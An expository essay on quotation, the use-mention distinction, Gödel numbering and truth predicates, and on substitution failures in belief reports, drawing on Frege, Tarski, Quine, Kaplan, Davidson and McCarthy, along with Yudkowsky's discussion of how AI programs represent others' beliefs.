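# Quotation, Reference and Self-Reference in Formal Reasoning about Truth

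## Sentences, their names and three meanings of "true"

Logicians who study truth need a language in which they can say which sentences are true, which have proofs and which follow from others. Such a language needs names for sentences, and it is easy to confuse a sentence with its name or with what it describes. The sentence "snow is white", the name of that sentence and the whiteness of the snow are three different things, but ordinary descriptions of all three use the same three words. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, complained in 1891 that even celebrated mathematicians confused signs with the things they signify. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski based his theory of truth on keeping the two separate. Anyone who writes a program that stores beliefs about other people's beliefs faces the same difficulty.

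Two questions recur in this subject: which errors in reasoning about truth, belief and proof disappear once a writer marks every quotation properly, and which remain? The best-known candidate for an error that remains is the liar paradox, which starts from a sentence such as "This sentence is not true."

### Use and mention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) introduces the distinction with two sentences: "Jim went to Paris" and "'Jim' has three letters". A speaker uses the word "Jim" in the first to talk about a man, and mentions it in the second to talk about the word itself. The quotation marks show this change of topic. Without them, the second sentence would be about the man, and could be true only if "letters" meant mail.

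Nobody confuses Jim with his name. The mistake is easier to make in mathematics, because the things signified are invisible and only the signs are on the page. In *Function and Concept*, the 1891 lecture that contains his complaint, Frege argued that 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 are the same, not merely equal, and that only the signs differ. He compared the opposing view to taking the sweet-smelling violet and *Viola odorata* for two flowers because their names sound different. A numeral has chemical properties that depend on its ink, while the number 1 has the property of being the result of multiplying itself by itself, which no chemical test of the ink could reveal. Philosophers still diagnose such confusions. Azzouni set out in 2025 to clear up a collection of supposed use-mention confusions in epistemology, and *Use/Mention and Another Hot Mess* applies his tools to the philosophy of linguistics.

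The distinction between use and mention is easy to illustrate, but philosophers dispute its exact definition. One might say that a speaker mentions an expression by using it to refer to itself. That makes mention a kind of use, and it assumes that quotations refer to things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as an open question. A. W. Moore, in *How Significant is the Use/Mention Distinction?*, argues that the distinction cannot be both sharp and as important as philosophers take it to be. He thinks the important question is what a speaker is talking about, and that the answer is often a matter of degree. For example, the report that Christopher, who cannot remember his four-times table, "thinks that three fours are sixteen" contains no quotation marks, yet it may well convey something about the words he recites. In "Arthur was so named after an uncle", the speaker both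 uses and mentions the name. These examples are good reasons for caution about English, but they matter little for formal languages, whose designers can specify exactly which expressions name sentences.

### Object language, metalanguage and a numerical name

People call many things true, including beliefs and propositions (what sentences express, whatever the language). *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) applies "true" to sentences for convenience. Tarski therefore always had to speak of truth in a particular language, since the same string of words can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another. The subject of "is true" must be a noun or something that works like one, so in "X is true" one must replace X with the name of a sentence. His more general reason is that any remark about an object contains a name of the object, not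 the object itself. Writers may be tempted to use a sentence in place of its name because a sentence, unlike a city such as Paris, fits on the page.

Tarski called the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. In "'La neige est blanche' is true", the object language is French and the metalanguage is English. The metalanguage must be able to name every sentence of the object language, and it must contain those sentences or translations of them so that one can state the conditions under which they are true. The two terms are relative, because if someone asks whether that English sentence is true, English becomes the object language and the discussion moves to a metalanguage one level up.

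Quotation marks are only one way to name a sentence. Tarski also described "snow is white" as the sentence of three words whose first word consists of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters of the English alphabet, and so on through the other two. *The Quotation is Not the Referent*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, writes the phrase "morning star" as 13.15.18.14.9.14.7.0.19.20.1.18, with 0 for the space. He uses numbers because a phrase in quotation marks looks so much like the phrase without them that readers confuse the two. They are less likely to confuse a row of numbers with the planet the phrase refers to.

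Logicians go one step further and use a single number. Here is a small coding of that kind. Let the digits 0 to 9 have the codes 10 to 19, the plus sign 20, the equals sign 21, and the opening and closing brackets 22 and 23. The signs of "2+2=4" then have the codes 12, 20, 12, 21 and 14, and writing these in a row gives

1220122114.

Splitting the number into pairs of digits from the left recovers the sentence. Facts about spelling therefore become facts about digits. For example, a sentence contains an equals sign exactly when one of its pairs is 21. It is harder to tell from the digits whether a sentence is true. The true sentence "2+2=4" has the number 1220122114, and the false sentence "2+2=5" has the next number, 1220122115.

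Such a number is called a Gödel number, after the logician Kurt Gödel, and ⌜A⌝ is the standard notation for the name of a sentence A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that ⌜A⌝ is formally the numeral of A's Gödel number. On the coding above, ⌜2+2=4⌝ is the numeral "1220122114". (The entry's language of arithmetic has only the numerals 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on, where S means "the successor of", so there the name would need 1,220,122,114 copies of the letter S.) The A in ⌜A⌝ is a placeholder in the metalanguage, so the corner marks give a name of whatever sentence replaces it, not of the letter A.

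The sentence of five signs, the ten-digit numeral that names it, and the fact that two and two make four are three different things, and the fact has no spelling. Yudkowsky's essay compares losing a level of quotation to losing a unit in physics, where a careless calculation can give the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres instead of metres per second.

### The constant, the operator and the predicate

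With names in hand, it becomes possible to see that "true" does three grammatically different jobs.

The first meaning comes from Frege. He held that just as "2²" stands for the number 4, the whole equation "2² = 4" stands for an object, a truth value that he called the True. "2 > 1" stands for the same object, so (2² = 4) = (2 > 1) is a correct equation. If "true" names that object, one can also write (2+2=4) = true. Here "true" is the truth value constant, familiar to programmers from languages in which the test 2+2==4 returns True. Frege saw the objection that "2² = 4" and "2 > 1" differ in meaning. He replied by distinguishing what an expression stands for from the thought it expresses, just as "2⁴" and "4·4" present the same number in two ways.

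Treating "true" as a constant requires counting a sentence as a kind of name. Michael Dummett, Frege's best-known commentator, called that doctrine disastrous because it kept Frege from seeing the unique role of sentences, which other expressions exist to help form. Yet Dummett also conceded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) reports, that simply denying that truth values are objects looks like a weak response. The two remarks are compatible, since one can accept truth values as objects and still refuse to let a sentence stand where a name should. Standard first-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some", does not let sentences serve as names. In it, (2+2=4) = true is not a formula, because the equals sign needs a name on each side.

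In "It is true that 2+2=4", the word "true" is part of a truth operator. The phrase "it is true that" combines with a complete sentence to form another complete sentence, as "it is not the case that" does. The speaker is still using "2+2=4" to talk about numbers. Frege observed that "It is true that 5 is a prime number" has the same content as "5 is a prime number", and he seems to be right about cases like this, where the sentence called true is stated in full.

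The truth predicate, Tr, attaches to the name of a sentence, as in Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝) or, with the sentence's code number written out, Tr(1220122114). The speaker mentions "2+2=4" and ascribes a property to it.

English does not clearly distinguish the last two. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, shows this with "It is necessary that water is H₂O". Dividing the sentence after "that" gives an operator and a sentence, while dividing it before "that" gives a predicate and the noun-like clause "that water is H₂O". "It is true that" allows the same two divisions, and philosophers disagree about which gives the correct logical form. Kevin Mulligan has argued for the operator. *The Truth about Predicates and Connectives* finds little evidence for his view in the theory of syntax, though it does not count that as a refutation. On the prosentential theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's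 *Prosentential Theory of Truth* traces to Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap, "is true" helps to form expressions that stand in for sentences, much as pronouns stand in for nouns, and does not ascribe a property.

The main argument for treating truth as a predicate is that it lets us generalise. "Every theorem in this book is true" does not state the theorems, so there is nothing to put after the operator "it is true that". A logician would write "for every x, if x is a theorem in this book, then Tr(x)", where the variable x stands in the place of a name. Halbach points out that an operator cannot go in front of x because, like "not", it needs a sentence. Nicolai and Stern describe this power to generalise as one of the widely acknowledged uses of the truth predicate. They also describe an alternative, which keeps the operator and adds variables that stand in the place of whole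 sentences. Someone who accepts such variables needs a predicate much less, so a good part of the dispute is about which variables a language should have.

From here on, "it is true that" is the operator and Tr is the predicate. Except where it mentions Frege, the table uses the stricter grammar, which distinguishes sentences from names.

| Expression | Verdict |
|---|---|
| (2+2=4) = true | Grammatical only if sentences count as names of truth values, as they did for Frege |
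| ⌜2+2=4⌝ = true | Grammatical if the language has the constant, but false: a sentence is not a truth value |
| It is true that 2+2=4 | Grammatical |
| It is true that ⌜2+2=4⌝ | Ungrammatical, like "It is true that Jim": a name in the place of a sentence |
| Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝) | Grammatical |
| Tr(2+2=4) | Ungrammatical: a sentence in the place of a name |
| Tr(21) | Grammatical, but 21 is the code of the equals sign, which is not a sentence and so not a true one |

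The choice between operator and predicate can matter, even though anybody who accepts "It is true that 2+2=4" will also accept Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝). *Multi-indexing and the intransparancy of truth* gives an example. Suppose that people once used "Madagaskar" for a part of the African mainland, until an influential cartographer put the name on an island by mistake and everyone followed his maps. His error caused the sentence "Madagaskar is an island" to be true, but it did not cause Madagaskar to be an island, which is a result of geology. Similarly, if people had used the figure 4 for the number five, "2+2=4" would have been a false sentence, although two and two would still have made four.

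Moore would object that in ordinary talk "'Grass is green' is true" can mean exactly the same as "It is true that grass is green", and he may be right. A formal language rules out this reading, which is an advantage for reasoning about sentences.

### "True" applied twice

Suppose one person says that 2+2=4, a second says that what the first said is true, and a third says that what the second said is true. If "true" is a predicate, the second and third speakers each put the previous statement inside a name.

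| Level | Statement | What the speaker uses | What the speaker mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2+2=4 | The numerals and the signs + and = | Nothing |
| 1 | Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝) | Tr and the name ⌜2+2=4⌝ | The sentence "2+2=4" |
| 2 | Tr(⌜Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝)⌝) | The outer Tr and the long name after it | The whole level-1 statement, with its Tr and its name |

The third speaker uses one Tr and mentions the other. On paper the two look alike, but the coding makes the difference plain. Give Tr the code 24. The level-1 statement, Tr(1220122114), has thirteen signs, and its Gödel number is 24221112121011121211111423. The level-2 statement is therefore

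Tr(24221112121011121211111423).

Only one Tr still appears. The inner Tr has become 24, the first two digits of the number. The ten digits that named "2+2=4" no longer appear in a row, because each digit has been replaced by its own code.

By contrast, we can repeat the operator any number of times without mentioning a sentence. Someone who says "It is true that it is true that 2+2=4" is still talking about numbers. Using the constant doesn't involve mentioning a sentence either. The equation (2+2=4) = true stands for the True, so ((2+2=4) = true) = true is also correct.

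All these statements hold if 2+2=4 does, but the truth predicate in them can be understood in two ways. For Tarski, the Tr at level 1 belongs to a metalanguage, and calling the level-1 statement true requires a further metalanguage with its own truth predicate. The outer Tr and the inner Tr are then two different predicates with the same spelling. One could instead let a single predicate apply to sentences that contain it. Every name in the level-2 statement is legitimate on either reading, so the choice between them cannot be settled by quotation alone.

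## Why equals cannot always be swapped for equals

If two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. Classical logic therefore has a rule called the substitution of identicals, which says that if a = b, we may replace "a" with "b" in any statement we have proved. For example, from 2+2 = 4 and (2+2)+3 = 7, we can infer that 4+3 = 7. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on Read the Sequences gives two arguments that apply this rule to beliefs and end in nonsense.

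One of them is about the planet Venus, which appears for months at a time before sunrise and for months at a time after sunset. Mary doesn't know that she is seeing one planet. She thinks that the morning star is the god Lucifer and that the evening star is the god Venus. Yudkowsky's version also involves John, who knows more astronomy than Mary, but the core of it needs only her:

1. The morning star = the evening star.
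2. Mary believes that the morning star is Lucifer.
3. So Mary believes that the evening star is Lucifer.

The other argument is about arithmetic:

1. (2+2=4) = true.
2. (Fermat's Last Theorem) = true.
3. I believe 2+2=4.
4. So I believe true.
5. So I believe Fermat's Last Theorem.

"Fermat's Last Theorem" is short here for the sentence "No positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2." Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it, yet by this argument anyone who believes a single truth would already believe it. The argument applies equally to any other truth, so whoever believes one truth would believe them all, and the same would hold for falsehoods.

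Lines 1 and 2 of the Fermat argument need the truth value constant and Frege's grammar, in which a sentence can stand beside an equals sign. The Venus argument does not need the constant, since its line 1 is an ordinary identity between a planet and itself. Both arguments also contain a belief report. That premise needs a named sentence, but both arguments treat the words after "believes" as words in use, open to substitution like any others.

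### The arguments with quotation names

Let Bel(Mary, ⌜A⌝) mean that Mary believes the sentence A to be true. (Such a predicate brings paradoxes of its own once it applies to sentences that contain it.) The premises about Venus become

the morning star = the evening star

Bel(Mary, ⌜the morning star is Lucifer⌝)

The rule can replace "the morning star" only where the term occurs, and it does not occur in the belief report. The corner marks keep the quoted sentence readable, but they stand for its code number. With that number written out, the report is Bel(Mary, n) for some very long numeral n, which contains no name of a planet. To infer Bel(Mary, ⌜the evening star is Lucifer⌝), we would need the two quoted sentences to be identical. They are different sentences with different code numbers, so the rule does not permit the inference.

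In the Fermat argument, lines 1 and 2 become Tr(⌜2+2=4⌝) and Tr(⌜Fermat's Last Theorem⌝). These formulas attribute the same property to two sentences, which does not make the sentences identical. Keeping Frege's constant would not help the argument. On the coding used earlier, line 3 is Bel(I, 1220122114), where the number is the code for "2+2=4", and the equation (2+2=4) = true cannot be used to substitute anything in that formula.

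The rule of substituting equals for equals still holds. From Bel(I, 1220122114) and 1220122114 = 2 × 610061057, we may infer Bel(I, 2 × 610061057). This inference is correct because both terms name the sentence "2+2=4". Likewise, if that sentence is the first one on a certain blackboard, then I believe the first sentence on the blackboard, even if I have never seen the blackboard.

Yudkowsky calls the original mistake a type error, like subtracting 5 grams from 20 metres. The same mistake is easy to make in a program. In most programming languages, a call such as believes(me, 2+2==4) evaluates 2+2==4 before the function runs, so the function receives only True and cannot recover the sentence the programmer wrote. A compiler would accept the call if the programmer had declared that the function takes a truth value. The error is in that declaration, which should have specified a sentence. Yudkowsky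 similarly traces the mistake to how somebody wrote the AI, which stores its beliefs about Mary's beliefs in the same form as its beliefs about the planet.

However, he misplaces the quotation marks when he writes that Mary believes the "morning star" is Lucifer, putting them around the name alone. A commenter on the original posting of the Read the Sequences essay objected that Mary's beliefs are about the world, and that nobody ever thought a god was a string of words. The essay is open to this objection if read literally. Putting the whole sentence in quotation marks answers it, because Bel then relates Mary to a sentence, and that sentence is about the sky when somebody uses it.

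Another commenter doubted that use and mention are relevant here, arguing that Lois Lane can look for Superman without looking for Clark Kent because she doesn't know they are the same man, and that her ignorance is not a category mistake. The commenter is right about Lois, whose ignorance explains why she treats two sentences differently. But someone who writes down her beliefs still has to keep those sentences apart, and the type distinction is meant to guide that person.

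### John's beliefs about Mary's beliefs

Yudkowsky's full version of the Venus argument asks what John must believe. John knows that the morning star is the evening star, and he believes that Mary believes that the morning star is Lucifer. Must he believe that Mary believes that the evening star is Lucifer? With every quotation in place, the premises are

Bel(John, ⌜the morning star = the evening star⌝)

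Bel(John, ⌜Bel(Mary, ⌜the morning star is Lucifer⌝)⌝)

Suppose we quoted only once, so that John believes the sentence "Mary believes that the morning star is Lucifer", with no quotation marks around "the morning star is Lucifer". The outer quotation marks would prevent us from substituting, since everything John believes is inside a name, but John could still substitute. He believes that the morning star is the evening star, and he knows he can apply the substitution rule to any sentence he believes. He can correctly infer "the evening star is bright" from "the morning star is bright", but by the same rule he would wrongly infer from the sentence about Mary that she believes the evening star is Lucifer.

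The inner quotation marks prevent this. The sentence John believes is then "Bel(Mary, n)", and his beliefs about astronomy are not about n. The inner quotation marks keep what John knows out of Mary's beliefs, just as the outer ones keep what we know out of John's. John could reach the conclusion legitimately if he also believed that Mary believes the sentence "the morning star = the evening star" and that she draws simple inferences from what she believes. These would be further premises about Mary, and in Yudkowsky's story she does not believe that sentence.

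### Opaque contexts, according to Frege and Quine

A position in a sentence is an opaque context if swapping two names of the same thing there can change the truth value. Quotation marks create the clearest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on quotation notes that "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true and "'Unmarried man' has eight letters" is false, although the two expressions mean the same. Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, gives an example that depends on an accident of spelling. "Canines are larger than felines" contains the letters of "nine" but has nothing to do with the number. "Hegel believed that nine is greater than five" falls between these cases and plain arithmetic. The number is clearly relevant to it, yet replacing "nine" with "the number of planets", which was nine when Kaplan wrote, can make it false.

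Frege's *On Sense and Reference* (1892) offers an answer to both of Yudkowsky's arguments. A name has a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference but different senses. Frege held that when somebody reports what another person thinks, the words stand for their usual sense instead of their usual reference. So in "Mary believes that the morning star is Lucifer", "the morning star" stands for a sense, and it is irrelevant that both names usually refer to the same planet. The rule of substitution needs no exception, because the two names do not stand for the same thing in the report.

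Whole sentences behave the same way. A sentence standing alone refers to its truth value, but after "believes that" it refers to the thought it normally expresses. Frege's evidence was that the truth value of the embedded sentence makes no difference to whether the report is true. For example, it is correct to report both that Copernicus believed that the planetary orbits are circles, which is false, and that he believed that the Sun's apparent motion comes from the real motion of the Earth, which is true. Frege foresaw the objection that sentences never refer to truth values, because substitution fails in belief reports. He replied that the same reasoning would wrongly show that "morning star" never refers to Venus. He could therefore accept lines 1 and 2 of the Fermat argument and still reject line 4.

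W. V. Quine accepted the phenomenon but distrusted intensions, his term for senses, thoughts and the like. He complained that nobody could say clearly when two of them are the same. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, does not allow substitution in the words after "believes that", and then suggests using quotation to avoid intensions. Instead of "Mary believes that the morning star is Lucifer", we write that Mary believes-true "the morning star is Lucifer". The believer does not have to speak the language of the quotation. Quine was willing to say that a mouse that fears a cat fears true a certain English sentence. He thought this way of speaking unnatural but not wrong.

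Kaplan describes the disagreement as a choice between opacity and ambiguity, and illustrates it with the remark that F.D.R. ran for office many times, whereas "F.D.R. ran on television only once". The second "F.D.R." names a television show, so it would be perverse to treat "ran on television" as a special context in which the president's name does not refer in the usual way. Frege thought that belief reports contain the same kind of ambiguity, but that it is harder to notice. Kaplan prefers this view, but admits that we still have to find the objects that words in belief reports stand for. Quotation suggests one candidate, the sentence itself, which at least has a definite spelling.

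### Mike's telephone number

The AI researcher John McCarthy came across the problem while trying to write down what a program needs to know about other people's knowledge. In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (McCarthy, 1979), he supposes that Mary and Mike have the same telephone number. If Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat also dialled Mary's, but Pat can know Mike's number without knowing that it is Mary's too. A program that misses this distinction will ask Pat for Mary's number even though Pat may not know it.

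A program might get this wrong. Suppose the number is 333-3333 and the program records Pat's knowledge as knows(Pat, 333-3333). When the program later checks whether Pat knows Mary's number, it looks up the number, gets 333-3333, finds the matching record, and returns yes. The record contains the number but not the description under which Pat knows it.

McCarthy's remedy was to have two terms where English has one. In his notation a capital letter marks a concept and a small letter marks the thing, so "mike" is the man and "Mike" is the concept of him. The term "telephone mike" stands for the number, and "Telephone Mike" stands for the concept of Mike's number. The facts are then

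telephone mary = telephone mike

Telephone Mary ≠ Telephone Mike

true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)

Substitution is unrestricted, but we still cannot derive "true Know(Pat, Telephone Mary)", because the identity between the numbers does not make the concepts identical. That would require the further premise that Pat knows the two numbers are equal, along with suitable axioms about knowledge.

The word "true" in that last formula also blocks the Fermat argument. Know(Pat, Telephone Mike) is a proposition, which is an object in McCarthy's theory, and one has to put "true" in front to assert it. Propositions and truth values are different kinds of objects, so two different propositions remain different even when both are true. The notation can also be nested, so Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)) is the proposition that Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number.

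McCarthy did all this without quotation marks, and he declined to say what a concept is. His system therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that the program needs a type distinction, but it also shows that the second type doesn't have to consist of strings of words.

### The slingshot

It may look as if the Fermat argument depends entirely on the odd equation (2+2=4) = true, so that anybody who refuses to write it is safe. A family of arguments known as the slingshot suggests otherwise. Its conclusion, in the words of Cohen (2008), in *The Slingshot*, is that "any two sentences that have the same truth-value have the same denotation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* traces the idea to Frege and the first explicit version to the logician Alonzo Church in 1943. Here is one of the shorter versions that it describes, applied to our two sentences:

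1. 2+2=4.
2. 7 = the number x such that x = 7 and 2+2=4.
3. 7 = the number x such that x = 7 and Fermat's Last Theorem holds.
4. Fermat's Last Theorem holds.

Lines 1 and 2 are logically equivalent. If 2+2=4, the description in line 2 picks out 7 and the equation is true; otherwise it picks out nothing and the equation is false. Lines 3 and 4 are equivalent for the same reason. Line 3 differs from line 2 only in using a different description of the number 7. The argument assumes that every sentence designates something, that logically equivalent sentences designate the same thing, and that replacing a term with another term for the same object does not change what a sentence designates. On these assumptions, all four lines designate the same thing, which can hardly be anything but a truth value. The same argument works for any two truths, including "Socrates is wise" and "Mount Everest is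 high".

Church used his version against Rudolf Carnap's view that sentences designate propositions. The philosopher Donald Davidson used another version against the view that true sentences correspond to facts, since they would all correspond to a single fact, which he called the Great Fact. Neither conclusion has to be accepted, because the argument's assumptions can be rejected. The philosophers Jon Barwise and John Perry reject both the assumption about equivalent sentences and the one about exchanging terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

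Suppose we write "I believe that" in front of all four lines. Suppose also that I believe whatever is logically equivalent to something I believe, and that two descriptions of the same number can be exchanged inside my beliefs. Then if I believe that 2+2=4, I also believe Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the truth value constant appears nowhere. So banning the constant is not enough to prevent the collapse. Quotation names do prevent it, because the four lines are different sentences with different numbers, and a person can believe one without believing the next.

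### Whether the mistake is a type error

The feature that stops the slingshot also makes quotation easy to criticize, because it separates beliefs that sensible people would count as one. "The morning star is Lucifer and the evening star is Venus" and "The evening star is Venus and the morning star is Lucifer" have different names, so the logic allows Mary to believe one and not the other, which seems absurd.

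The natural reply is to add the missing connections as rules, for example that whoever believes ⌜A and B⌝ also believes ⌜B and A⌝. McCarthy faced the same choice with his concepts. One can treat "not not Q" as the same proposition as Q, or say only that the two always agree in truth value. One can also identify all sentences related in some chosen way, provided that related sentences always agree in truth value. But McCarthy noted that if logical equivalence is the test, no general procedure can decide whether two expressions stand for the same concept once the language includes "all" and "some". He also mentions that Carnap needed a narrower relation than logical equivalence to avoid implying that everyone knows Fermat's Last Theorem merely because it is true. It is better to start with too many distinctions than too few, because a rule can link two separate sentences but cannot separate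 two beliefs that the notation has already merged.

Quotation can also lead to that opposite mistake. *Types, Tokens and Names* (2009) retells Kaplan's story of a Babylonian who already calls the morning star "Phosphorus". One evening he sees a star just as beautiful and names it "Phosphorus" too, in honour of the first, without realising that it is the same planet. He now has two sets of beliefs about one planet, and the name is spelled the same way in both. If he believes that Phosphorus is visible tonight, we can't tell from the quoted sentence which set the belief belongs to. Subscripts on the two names would fix this, but we would be adding them because we already knew how his beliefs were organised. Spelling is a convenient but sometimes bad substitute for what distinguishes one belief from another.

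Church raised a different objection, about meaning. If "Mary believes that the morning star is Lucifer" is translated into German as "Mary glaubt, dass der Morgenstern Luzifer ist", Otto, who knows no English, learns what Mary believes. In the version with quotation, Mary believes-true the English sentence "the morning star is Lucifer". A German translation of this version must leave the quoted words in English, because the report is about those words. *Sharpening Frege's Argument against the Metalinguistic solution*, which applies a similar test to "the morning star = the evening star", points out that translating the quoted words too would confuse use and mention. Otto therefore learns only that Mary believes whatever a certain English sentence means. Since the two German reports give him different information, the two English reports cannot have the same meaning.

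This argument seems correct, and it refutes the claim that "believes that" is quotation without the quotation marks. It does not refute Frege's view, on which the German and English sentences express the same thought. But a notation for beliefs can replace the English idiom without being synonymous with it. It has to record who believes what and support the right predictions. McCarthy defends his own notation as a way of drawing correct conclusions about what a person will do, and concedes that as an analysis of the English it "may be considered rather tenuous". As Quine noted, the notation must name the language as well as the sentence, because the same string of letters might by coincidence mean something else in another language.

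The hardest case for quotation is a sentence like "There is a planet that Mary believes to be Lucifer". It seems to be true, and the planet is Venus. The obvious formula is "for some planet x, Bel(Mary, ⌜x is Lucifer⌝)", but "for some planet x" does not bind the x between the corner marks, because that x is only a letter in the spelling of a sentence. We still need such statements. Quine compares "Ralph believes there are spies", which is true of most people, with "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy", which is true only if Ralph suspects a particular person.

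His solution was to move the object out of the quotation. Belief can relate a believer, an incomplete sentence and an object. For example, Mary believes "y is Lucifer" satisfied by Venus. The name "Venus" is now in an ordinary position, where we may replace it with a variable or any other name of the planet. So it follows that Mary believes "y is Lucifer" satisfied by the evening star. This is the conclusion of the original Venus argument, and it is true in this sense. An English speaker who says "Mary believes that the evening star is Lucifer" may mean only that Mary takes a certain planet, the one we see in the evening, for Lucifer. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is right about reports of the sentences Mary accepts, but not about reports of this other kind, where the substitution is valid.

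Mary presumably also believes "y is not Lucifer" satisfied by the same planet, since she takes the evening star for a different god. Quine's example of Ralph has the same consequence. Ralph has seen one man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, both in a brown hat under suspicious circumstances and at the beach. He believes Ortcutt a spy because of the first encounter and not a spy because of the second. Ralph is not contradicting himself, because he has never combined the two beliefs, and it does not follow from them that he believes "y is a spy and y is not a spy" satisfied by Ortcutt.

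It is less clear when we may pass from a quoted belief to one of these three-place beliefs. Quine thought the step generally permissible. But suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He will then believe the sentence "the shortest spy is a spy". If there is a shortest spy, the step lets us conclude that Ralph believes that person to be a spy, even though he has no information about who it is. The step therefore needs a further condition that connects Ralph with the person, and quotation marks do not provide one.

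## Quotation marks with variables inside them

The formula "for some planet x, Bel(Mary, ⌜x is Lucifer⌝)" failed because nothing outside the corner marks could bind the x inside them. Quine's remedy was to move the reference to the planet outside the quotation. A bolder remedy would be to let quantifiers bind variables inside quotation marks, so that a quotation containing a variable names different sentences for different values of it. Logicians have a stronger reason to want this than belief reports, because it would let them state in one line when any sentence is true: for all p, 'p' is true if and only if p. Whether quotation marks can work this way depends on what kind of expression a quotation is.

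### What kind of expression a quotation is

On the simplest view, which Tarski described in the 1930s, a quotation, marks included, is a single word, and the letters between the marks are only part of its spelling. Quine wrote in 1940 that the name "Cicero" has no more to do with "'Cicero' has six letters" than the verb "let" has to do with the word "letters". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the proper name theory and shows how easily it deals with variables. "There is a birth dearth in Europe" contains the letters of "earth", but nobody would generalise it to "for some x, there is a birth dx in Europe". If quotation marks are just two more letters in a word, the quantifier in "for some x, 'x' has eight letters" cannot bind the x inside the quotation marks either.

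The proper name theory has more trouble explaining how we understand new quotations. A reader who has never seen the ornament ❦ immediately understands "'❦' is not a letter in any language", whereas somebody who meets an unfamiliar personal name has to find out whose it is. In *Quotation* (1979), Davidson complained that on this theory quotations form no more of a category than names that begin and end with the letter a, like "Atlanta" and "Alabama". His other objection, which he thought decisive, was that there are infinitely many quotations, and if none of them has any structure, no finite theory can state the conditions under which sentences containing them are true. Mario Gómez-Torrente has since replied that some names do follow a rule, because anybody can work out which street "East 6th Street" names. On this view quotations can remain names, but they follow a rule, which we still have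 to state.

Another option is to replace the quotation with a description of how the quoted expression is spelled. The philosopher Peter Geach took words as the units, while Tarski and Quine took letters. In Geach's version, "Alice swooned" becomes 'Alice'⌢'swooned', where ⌢ means "followed by". Variables now cause no trouble, because they stand outside the quotation marks. If 'Alice'⌢'swooned' is a sentence, then for some x, x⌢'swooned' is a sentence. Here x replaces the name of a word, and its values are expressions.

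Davidson objected that the quotation marks are unnecessary in such a description, since we could give the two words the names "alc" and "sw" and write alc⌢sw instead. We also cannot spell out an expression whose parts have no names yet, but we can quote one, as teachers do when they introduce Chinese characters to people who have never seen one. The theory therefore fails as an account of English quotation. It suits formal languages well because they have a fixed alphabet, and the numerical codes used earlier are descriptions of this kind.

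On Davidson's own theory, quotation marks work like the word "this" and point at the words inside them. "'Alice swooned' is a sentence" becomes "Alice swooned. The expression of which this is a token is a sentence", where a token is a particular inscription. Since we can point at anything, we can quote new symbols. But a quantifier outside the quotation marks cannot bind a variable inside them, because the quoted words are not part of the sentence we use to point at them. One objection is that a speaker can use "this" to refer to a nearby penguin, but nobody can use the quotation "'Bachelor'" to do so.

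One could require the pointing to be at whatever stands between the marks. Ludwig and Ray (2018), in *Unity in the Variety of Quotation*, argue that this makes the pointing superfluous and leaves a simpler rule: for any expression, the result of putting quotation marks around it refers to that expression. This disquotational theory applies to ❦ as soon as somebody writes it between quotation marks, and it explains why a quotation contains what it refers to.

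The rule conflicts with linguists' usual assumption that phrases built in the same way from parts with the same meanings have the same meaning. In *Pure quotation in linguistic context*, Rabern illustrates this with "eggplant" and "aubergine", which are synonyms but whose quotations refer to different words. Rabern avoids the conflict by letting the reference of the quotation marks depend on their place in the sentence, so that they refer to the expression beside them. Ludwig and Ray accept that quotation is an exception to the assumption.

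Some philosophers describe quotation marks, on the disquotational theory, as a function that takes an expression and returns the same expression. Ludwig and Ray call this a mistake. In "the mother of Jane", "Jane" refers to somebody and the phrase refers to that person's mother, so we can replace the name with a variable and write "the mother of x". Between quotation marks, "Jane" does not refer to anybody, so we cannot replace it with a variable. Ludwig and Ray seem to be right about ordinary quotation, since their rule gives the reference of every quotation without making any of them depend on a variable.

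### The sixteenth letter of the alphabet

On any of these theories, 'p' in its ordinary sense names the sixteenth letter of the alphabet. The attempted generalisation about truth therefore reads:

for all p, the sixteenth letter of the alphabet is true if and only if p.

This is false, because if we put "snow is white" for the last p, and then "snow is not white", the letter has to be both true and not true. *Tarski's theory of truth* (Speaks 2005) discusses a similar attempt to define "x is true" as "for some S, x = 'S' and S". Since 'S' is the nineteenth letter of the alphabet, this definition makes that letter the only true thing.

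We would like to replace both occurrences of p at once and get "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Tarski replied that we have no more right to replace a letter inside a quotation than to replace the "t" in "true". The philosopher Scott Soames answers that we can list certain letters as variables and replace only those, wherever they occur. "For all p" then means that every result of replacing p with a sentence, both inside and outside quotation marks, is correct. This reading, called substitutional quantification, gives us the generalisation we wanted. But as Speaks notes, "correct" here seems to mean "true", so it is doubtful whether we can use this reading to define truth.

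Quine's quasi-quotation combines the values of variables with fixed text, which is different from putting variables inside quotations. Quine wrote it with corner marks. Ludwig and Ray use square brackets, which avoid confusion with numerical names like ⌜A⌝. Let φ and ψ be variables whose values are expressions. Then [φ and ψ] is the result of writing the value of φ, then "and", then the value of ψ. If φ is the sentence "snow is white" and ψ is the sentence "grass is green", then [φ and ψ] is the sentence "snow is white and grass is green". The ordinary quotation "φ and ψ", by contrast, always names an expression that contains two Greek letters.

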